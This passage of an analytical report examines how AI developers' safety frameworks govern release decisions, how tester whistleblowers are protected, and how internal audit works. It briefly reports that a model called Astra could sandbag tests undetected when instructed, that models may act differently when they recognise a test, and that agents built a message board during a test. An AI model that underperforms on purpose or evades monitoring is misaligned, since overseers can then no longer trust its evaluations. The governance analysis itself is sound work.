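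If the volunteers had still not fixed the flaw by 17 February, the developer should have published enough information for hospitals to protect themselves, such as how to block image files from outside the building. It could have withheld the working attack for longer, but would have had to add the new date and the reason to the record.

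## How test results bind the company's release decisions

When testers find that their company's own model has become dangerous, the company has to decide whether to release it, and sometimes whether to go on building it. Each developer's safety framework sets out who makes that decision and how much a test result counts.

A committee may only have the right to advise, in which case the company's leaders can ignore it, or it may have a veto, so that a release waits until the committee agrees. A framework can also include a default rule that work stops or stronger protections apply once a model reaches a set level, unless someone with authority overrides the rule. A leader who overrides the rule has to do so in their own name, whereas they could ignore a committee's advice by doing nothing.

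### OpenAI's committee advises

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate protections in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

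Before a release, testers run automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for deeper research such as a laboratory study. If the model has reached the level, the group also reads a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen, how well each protection works and what risk remains. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the protections, or propose stronger ones.

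The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. OpenAI wrote that its leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The group makes the final decision on whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear, but otherwise only advises. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but a tester who disagrees with the group has no formal appeal.

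The framework also does not specify who writes the Capabilities Report, although that person decides how to describe an awkward result. In the 2023 beta version, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for reporting, but the team's later history is disputed.

By default, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. For High models, the protections must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the leaders who want to launch the model also judge what is sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch objected that the framework sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so isn't much of a commitment.

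In November 2026 OpenAI described a newer process, with one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. This should catch problems earlier. But the company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered release.

### Anthropic moved from a rule to a report

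Anthropic's policy used to depend mainly on a default rule. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards. Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was well short of the next threshold. Otherwise, it had to apply the stronger safeguards or, if it couldn't do so immediately, promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

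Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February, and version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July. The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do by itself, and relies much more on written argument. The main document is now the Risk Report. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a report every three to six months that covers threats, evidence, protections and past decisions. Anthropic can therefore release a model between reports.

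Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the ordinary decisions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to a world that already contains other companies' models. The Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors, therefore has a veto in these cases.

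In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. An outside review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the report before publishing it. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, along with lower alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches one. The February 2025 version provided for internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, to review and approve the plan for responding to an alert. Before a general release, the company writes a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable), and a governance body must find it adequate. This amounts to a formal veto held by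 Google's own executives. The third version, from September 2025, extended safety cases to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3, September 2025 |
| Threshold | High and Critical, in three fields | Separate levels for helping with known weapons and with new ones, among others | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts |
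| Main document | Capabilities Report, then Safeguards Report | Risk Report, plus a system card for each model | Safety case |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, sometimes outside ones | Safety and responsibility staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the case rests on marginal risk | An internal council |
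| Who can reverse it | The board | The board, under its ordinary powers | Senior management, under its ordinary powers |
| What the board sees | Whatever its safety committee asks for | Reports that need its approval; the Trust gets regular briefings | No fixed report |

None of the three companies gives its testing unit a veto. The unit's power comes from the document it helps write and from any default rule its results trigger.

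### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to TIME, members of its Frontier Red Team received results from a controlled trial which suggested that the model might help somebody make a biological weapon. The results were unclear, and Anthropic delayed the release for ten days until it was satisfied that the release was safe. It released the model on 24 February under its ordinary protections.

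The policy then in force, version 2.0, gave the final decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. Little is publicly known about which of them ordered the delay, or whether anyone argued against it. The default rule probably helped the testers. If the model had been close to the threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply stronger protections that it had not yet used on any model, so nobody could dismiss the result as minor. The leaders were also willing to listen, and the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had not been.

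### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's decision in August 2026 was larger and had more than one cause. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Separately, it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it reported that a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold, although others had continued under the new controls. Its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, did not restart until 28 August.

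OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The evidence for the rating was open to dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts had the model attack a browser while they supervised but did not help. Astra broke in after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they gave Astra the official version, and it broke into that in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take over a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The contractor Irregular got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

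The framework requires success against "many" hardened systems for a rating above High. OpenAI could have rated the model High by arguing that one browser and one operating system were not many. It chose the more burdensome rating, which is good evidence that it took the framework seriously.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own halt rule is less clear. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when Astra arrived, the framework still had no Critical standard for protections. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was in progress. OpenAI could reasonably read the framework to mean that the security requirements it announced on 7 August were the missing standard, and that any work meeting them could continue. But a company that writes a standard in the week it needs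 one can set it at a level it is able to meet. The rule would have constrained OpenAI much more if the standard had been written in 2025.

Who decided is only partly known. The 7 August announcement names no one and doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group. For the launch, the system card records that the group made a recommendation and the leadership then determined that the protections were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* quotes Glaese and Jain, the two executives who oversee safety, from a call with reporters on 1 September. They explained the decision but may not have made it. A fuller record would give the date of the group's recommendation, its content, and anything the leadership changed.

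### An unclear trial with eight days to go

Suppose Heron, the fictional model from the earlier examples, is eight days from release when the company receives the results of a biology trial. Forty volunteers with basic scientific training each wrote a plan for a difficult laboratory task, a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen. The 20 who used Heron scored 46 out of 100 on average, and the 20 who didn't scored 31. The difference is 15 points, but with so few people the true effect could be from about 1 point to 29. The company had decided beforehand that 20 points would be a worrying amount of help.

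Testing more volunteers might not settle the question. A three-week trial of 80 people would narrow the range to about 10 points either side of the average, so if the average stayed at 15, the true effect could still be anywhere from 5 to 25.

Under OpenAI's framework, the testers put the result in the Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group could note that 15 is below 20 and conclude that Heron isn't High. It could ask for the larger trial, which would delay the launch. Or it could treat Heron as High because nobody can rule it out, as OpenAI says it has done with earlier models. If the company already has High protections for biology from its last model, it can reuse them and launch on time. If Heron would be the first High model, adding those protections could delay the launch by months. The chief executive could also approve the launch before the group had finished. The board could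 reverse that decision, but the framework doesn't require anyone to show the board's committee the trial before the launch.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide, and their reason would affect who else had to approve. Suppose a rival has just released a model that gives novices about as much help as Heron does. If the two executives argue that Heron therefore adds little danger, they are relying on marginal risk, and the board and the Trust must approve. If they argue only that 15 is below 20, they don't need that approval. An executive in a hurry has a reason to prefer the second argument, even if the first is closer to what everyone involved believes. The Trust could ask for an outside review, but it would first have to know about the trial, and the review would be unlikely to finish in eight days.

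Both companies could avoid most of this by agreeing before the trial what an unclear result means. The simplest rule is to treat the model as having reached the worrying level if the range of plausible effects includes that level. Heron would get the stronger protections on the day the result arrived. The rule would catch some harmless models, particularly after small trials, but the company could reduce the number by paying for larger ones. At present, running a small, vague trial gives a company more freedom to interpret the result, when it should give the company less.

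### How results weaken before they reach a decision

Testing late can make an alarming result useless. OpenAI's framework requires the full set of tests before release, but requires earlier tests only if the company's forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous during development. A model rated Critical needs protections while it is still being developed, yet if testers first examine it shortly before launch, employees and automated agents may already have been using it for weeks. OpenAI was already working with Astra internally when it raised the alarm about the model, so it had work to pause.

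Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do. Astra scored 63% on one biology test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. That was well below the 80% threshold, but the model had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. A company could have reported only the lower score without saying anything false. OpenAI reported both, used the higher one, and described all its results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

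A model might also deliberately underperform in tests. Astra could do this without the monitors noticing when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI has not reported that it does so unprompted. The framework's answer is sensible: testers should find a method that overcomes the underperformance or else assume a conservative upper limit on the model's capabilities. But they need time and computing power to do either.

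Companies can also change the thresholds. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of its four original risks, because it no longer met the definition of severe harm and OpenAI thought other policies suited it better. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this argument unconvincing because the old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. A persuasion score can no longer delay a model under the framework.

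OpenAI changed its tests for Critical ability in biology, which looks more suspicious than it was in Astra's case. It retired two of its three tests, added three, and set new thresholds that it called preliminary, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of all of them. On predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, for example, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. The company had begun replacing the tests before it started testing Astra, and one of the old tests was badly flawed because a label in its files revealed how many answers were correct. OpenAI also ran the retired tests one last time, and Astra was far below the old thresholds as well. Other developers should also run retired tests alongside their replacements, so that readers can see whether the new tests changed the verdict.

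### When a rival releases first

All three companies have left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must also judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors and the approval rule for marginal risk. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its policy that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

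The argument for such clauses is that protections on one model do little good if anybody can get the same help from another. The usual worry is a race to the bottom, which OpenAI's last condition partly addresses. If two developers both followed that condition, neither could let its protections drop below the other's, so a race could only start if a third developer ignored it. But OpenAI can't apply the condition without knowing how well a rival's protections work, and outsiders rarely know that. An executive under pressure could easily conclude that a rival had launched a model carelessly when it had only said little about its protections.

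Anthropic's version gives the public more information but constrains the company less. GovAI explains that the company can use a Risk Report to say it considers the industry's total risk unacceptably high, and still proceed. Kaplan told TIME in February 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. He may be right that one company pausing alone would achieve little, but the commitment had also become expensive for Anthropic to keep.

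### Keeping judgement without losing the rule

The companies' other reason for flexibility is that tests measure capability poorly, and Astra's results support this argument. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. A release rule tied automatically to that score would have depended partly on what Astra had memorized from its training data. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and also relied on its experts.

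OpenAI also argues that it now releases models too often to investigate each one at length. It therefore runs quick automated tests on every model and occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. This is reasonable as long as someone can stop a launch when a quick test gives a strange result.

A company needs judgement to interpret a test result, but it needs much less freedom over what happens before it reaches a conclusion. It could therefore let experts interpret the tests, but write down two defaults beforehand. First, a model that the company can't clear by its launch date would count as having reached the threshold. Second, a new test would replace an old one only after the company had run both on the same model. The chief executive could override either default only by sending written reasons to the board's safety committee before the release. The testers should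 get a copy too, because they are most likely to notice if the reasons misstate their findings.

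## Protecting staff who report problems

A tester who sees that the company has misdescribed a result has to decide whether to report it. Often nobody else can, because outsiders see only what the company publishes and the few people who have read the transcripts usually work in the testing unit.

A staff warning can stay inside a company until a journalist hears of it. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that OpenAI left their warnings out of its 31 August reply to a letter from Representative Greg Casar. Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained about the omission in October, citing The New York Times.

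### What keeps testers quiet

A tester's confidentiality agreement usually covers nearly everything they would need to describe to report a problem. Testers who are dismissed for reporting one also normally lose any shares they have not yet earned. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they already had. It dropped those terms in May 2024, after press reports. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* records that Daniel Kokotajlo had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

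The evidence can also be dangerous, since a transcript may contain a working attack or steps towards building a weapon. A careful tester won't send such a transcript to a lawyer or a reporter, but a complaint without evidence is easy to dismiss.

Anonymity is difficult in small teams. Only four testers had access to Heron, the fictional model from the earlier examples, so an anonymous complaint about one of its runs would probably have come from one of them. The access log would show which of the four had recently opened the transcript. The company needs that log to protect dangerous material, but only the person investigating the complaint should be allowed to search it, never the unit's managers.

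### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment, in simultaneous meetings. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, reconstructs the events. OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after a news site reported on 1 September that its Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. About a week before the dismissals, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

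OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the same statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told the Journal that it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

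The three researchers published their own account on 8 October, in posts and in a letter to OpenAI's leadership. They all deny giving confidential information to outsiders, but OpenAI seems to have told each of them something different.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think.

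Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had helped write a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says that he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal the hardest of the three to explain.

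The dispute about METR is partly about Greenblatt, who had more than one role. METR had hired him as a contractor to help read the logs of the break-in. He had also drafted his own proposal against less readable models, and OpenAI's investigators suspected him of being the news site's source, which he denies. Messaging Greenblatt about the logs was probably part of Korbak's job, but messaging him on the same app about the design of the next model might not have been. Korbak's reply that "talking to METR" was his job, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), is therefore fair but doesn't settle the dispute.

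Outsiders can't establish what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, or what its policy said about METR's contractors. They also don't know whether other employees used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, which would be the most useful fact to have. If a dozen colleagues had done the same without penalty, the policy would look like a pretext. OpenAI may be unable to prove a leak from the disappearing messages, and the researchers can't use them to prove there wasn't one.

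thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noted that most outside commentators believed the researchers, given OpenAI's history. In April 2024 the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. That history justifies suspicion, but it isn't evidence of what anyone sent in 2026.

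OpenAI might be right about all three and still have handled the dismissals badly. It could have given each of them written reasons without revealing any secret, because they already knew whatever they had allegedly mishandled. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but their fear would not be surprising, because nobody has told them which conduct to avoid. The letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

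### Where a tester can report

| Channel | Who may learn the reporter's identity | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | The manager and anyone the manager tells | The manager, though nobody checks unless the report is logged |
| An anonymous internal line | Nobody by name, but colleagues may guess | The company; California requires monthly updates to the reporter |
| A named officer | The officer and any investigators | The officer, by whatever deadline the company sets |
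| The board | Directors and their lawyers, possibly including the chief executive | The committee's chair, usually with no deadline |
| A regulator | The agency's staff, and perhaps the company if the case goes to court | The agency; EU authorities normally owe the reporter feedback within three months |
| An outside assessor | The assessor, and the company if the contract requires it | Nobody, unless the contract says so |

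Staff can take most problems to their manager, such as a faulty prompt that someone can correct the same day, but they need someone else to report to if the manager ignored a result. A named officer can have a similar conflict of interest. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also shared the final decision on releases. Anthropic allowed for this conflict by letting staff take complaints about the officer to the board.

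OpenAI's directors have a good legal reason to listen to staff who report problems. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that they must consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. But a tester still needs a private way to reach them. An earlier investigation into Sam Altman's conduct gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member before his dismissal, so contact with the board doesn't guarantee protection. The safety committee should have its own address for reports, read by someone outside management.

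How privately staff can report problems to an outside assessor depends on the assessor's contract with the company. Apollo Research began a four-month assessment inside OpenAI in November. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would reveal to OpenAI which tester had bad news. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people the company hasn't approved.

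Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, which let Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The restriction on publishing is a reasonable guard against rumours. Requiring Apollo to involve OpenAI before talking to employees is much harder to defend. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff instead, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

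### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, in addition to imposing the incident-reporting duties described earlier. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
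|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and former workers | Employees and independent contractors |
| Which concerns qualify | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws, such as those on data protection | Breaches of federal law, security gaps that could let someone steal the technology, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
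| Protected recipients | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company's reporting channel or a public authority; the public in some cases | Federal agencies, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| Remedy | A court order to stop the retaliation, and legal fees | Interim protection and compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

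SB 53 gives more protection to a tester who reports that a result was ignored than to one who reports that a test was run carelessly. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, so a tester can report a breach of the framework without showing a catastrophic risk. But the framework may not cover whether a test environment needs a monitor. A tester who reported a missing monitor would then probably have to show a catastrophic risk, which is difficult if the likely victim is a single company. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but careless testing may not be illegal.

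None of the three laws clearly protects a private conversation with an assessor such as METR. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for talking to METR, SB 53 might not help him. His internal warnings about monitoring could give him a stronger claim, if they met the law's conditions. He would first have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to tell a court its legitimate reasons for firing him and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him for those reasons even without the warnings.

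SB 53's protections also leave out contractors, so an engineer at Irregular who reported an open internet connection in an Anthropic test would have to rely on other laws. The EU directive covers contractors, but a tester employed in San Francisco could struggle to enforce it. The directive also lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, which is a useful idea for developers everywhere. Under EU law, a developer could give that job to an assessor, and reports to the assessor would then count as reports through the company's own channel.

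### A rule for talking to assessors

A written rule could have settled most of the argument about METR before anybody sent a message. It might read:

- You may talk to any person named in a current assessment agreement about anything within its written scope. You don't need permission, and the assessor won't tell us who spoke.
- You may always describe what a model did in a test, which safeguards were off, who knew about a problem and what they decided.
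- Ask first before you share the design of an unreleased model, its training methods, a working attack, instructions for a weapon, customers' data or legal advice. You may still tell the assessor that such information exists and why it matters.
- Use the assessor's encrypted channel, which keeps every message. Your managers and our security team can't read it. Never set messages to disappear.
- If in doubt, ask the disclosure officer, who reports to the board's safety committee. The officer or a deputy will decide within one working day and reply in writing. If the answer is no, the assessor may publish the fact that we refused.
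- We won't discipline you for following a written answer. Before we dismiss anyone under this rule, we will give them written reasons and the committee will review the case.

Under this rule, Korbak could have discussed the break-in logs with Greenblatt as soon as METR's agreement named him. Using Signal chats with disappearing messages would clearly have been a violation. Balesni's proposal had nothing to do with the break-in, so he would have sent his edited draft to the disclosure officer, and written approval would have protected him. The rule would have done little for Wang except entitle her to written reasons if OpenAI had relied on it.

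Research leaders could advise the disclosure officer but not overrule them, because those leaders may be responsible for the work under investigation. In a case the Journal reported, OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were legitimate, but Glaese was responsible for some of the work METR was investigating.

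OpenAI has good reason to keep some things secret. A rival that learned how Astra works could save months of research, and might release something similar with weaker protections. Attackers also target assessors. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, in one case through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

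But a blanket exception for model designs would cover what the three researchers were worried about, since a design can determine whether anyone can read a model's reasoning. Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what its employees should share with METR. The draft rule lets an employee keep the method secret but describe its consequence, for example that the next model will do more of its thinking without writing it down. If the assessor needs the method to judge the risk, the disclosure officer can arrange for one person to read about it on the company's premises.

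A company can also protect many of its secrets when the assessor publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that publishing this evidence would risk giving others "a roadmap", but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Staff are still much safer under this arrangement than if they had to guess in every conversation what they may mention, because the company reviews the text before anyone outside the assessment reads it.

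The remaining danger is that assessors will remember one company's secrets when they work with another. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An agreement could keep anyone who has seen an unreleased design from working inside a rival for six months. But few people can do this work, so METR might then have trouble staffing both assessments.

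## Internal audit and board oversight

A board that relies on staff to report problems hears only about the ones somebody was willing to raise. Internal auditors look for problems whether or not anyone has complained. They work for the company but report to its board, which makes it harder for executives to hide the auditors' findings. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have internal audit teams.

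### The testing unit's place in the three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the three lines model, the standard division of these duties. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line supplies expertise and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the model to AI companies, with the department that develops and operates the AI as the first line and the risk management department as the second.

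A testing unit looks like a second-line team, because it checks models that researchers have built. But when it runs a model with reduced safeguards, the unit itself creates a risk and is responsible for it, like any first-line team. Independence from the researchers doesn't help here. Testers with no stake in the success of Heron, the fictional model from the earlier examples, would still be the wrong people to judge whether they had sealed its test network properly. The unit's own work therefore needs a second line too:

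| Activity | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building Heron | Research teams | Testing unit | Internal audit |
| Running a dangerous-capability test on Heron | Testing unit | Information security, which approves the test and sets the network rules | Internal audit |
| Finding flaws in other companies' software | Testing unit | Product security, which decides whom to tell | Internal audit |

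The security department can lose its independence in the same way. If its engineers build the test network, they are part of the first line for that network, and someone else has to try to break out of it.

### Schuett's argument

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the model to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued for the third line, internal audit, at the companies that build the most advanced models. He noted that non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. When a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust the methods behind that estimate.

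Schuett gave four reasons why a developer's capability tests might mislead its board. The testers may never test for some capability. Their results may not hold outside the laboratory. People who want to release the model may play down a bad result. Most tests also record what a model does without explaining why, which is a serious weakness if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. An internal auditor could examine how the testers chose their tests and sit in when they discuss the results. Staff could also make confidential reports to the auditor and share sensitive material without sending it outside the company.

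Schuett's evidence came from other industries, where studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies don't prove that the auditors caused the improvement, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. From public information, Schuett found no leading AI developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. He left open how a developer should set one up.

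### Choices in setting up the function

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, reviewed auditing standards and research on AI governance, then used reasoning to compare ways of designing such a function. They had no data from inside AI companies, so their findings are informed judgements about trade-offs and can't show that any particular design works at a developer.

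Internal auditors may not be independent enough even if they report to the board. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. A board committee should therefore hire the head of internal audit, set their pay and meet them regularly without executives present.

Auditors first choose whether to examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's decision-making. Auditing the model, such as by checking whether a capability test measured what the testers say it did, gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and the results go out of date quickly. Ordinary IT auditors already have the skills to examine the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and emergency response. Auditing decision-making is cheapest and stays valid longest, but decisions can look sound in company documents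 while the technology fails. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet attackers got in through known flaws that it had not fixed.

Internal auditors reviewing a testing unit should spend the most time on the systems around it, because open connections and missing monitors contributed to most of the harm in 2026. The paper is less helpful here. Its sample list of risks includes stolen model weights, insiders misusing an unreleased model and tests that overlook a dangerous capability, but not tests that harm people outside the company. Gomez and colleagues published it in December 2025, before the incidents, and a developer using the list today should add harm to outsiders at the top.

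Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists for particular jobs. A team made up entirely of employees knows the company well and keeps its secrets in-house, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Hiring a firm to do everything is quick and looks independent, but it means sharing more secrets with people who know less about the systems. A company can change its approach later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced the whole function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. An outside specialist who sells tests to the unit shouldn't also audit it.

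Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Models change much faster than that, but a full audit every few weeks would leave testers little time to test. Gomez and colleagues suggest supplementing the annual audit with six-to-eight-week reviews after serious problems and continuous automatic checks. A testing unit could start with a daily check that it holds an approval for each test it launched.

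The last choice is how much access to give auditors. Organisation charts and written procedures show only what is supposed to happen, so auditors also need interviews, incident records and technical evidence such as logs and test results to find out what actually happens. Auditing standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to support a firm conclusion, from limited assurance, which is all an auditor can offer with restricted access. A report that doesn't specify which kind it gives can easily mislead a board.

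European rules may push developers in this direction. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can decide whether internal auditors do this work.

### What boards can see now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, has the formal power to require protections or halt a release. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made oversight by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure. Not For Private Gain cites Kolter's later court testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back.

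It is less clear that the committee gets the information it needs. When the committee became independent in 2024, Peters reported for The Verge that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Leaders could describe what a model can do in such a briefing without mentioning that agents built themselves a message board during a test. Outsiders don't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures when the Hugging Face break-in began. The committee's members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff.

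The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government, so he should be well qualified to question how the company designs its tests. But he remains a government adviser, and the committee still needs someone with time to read logs.

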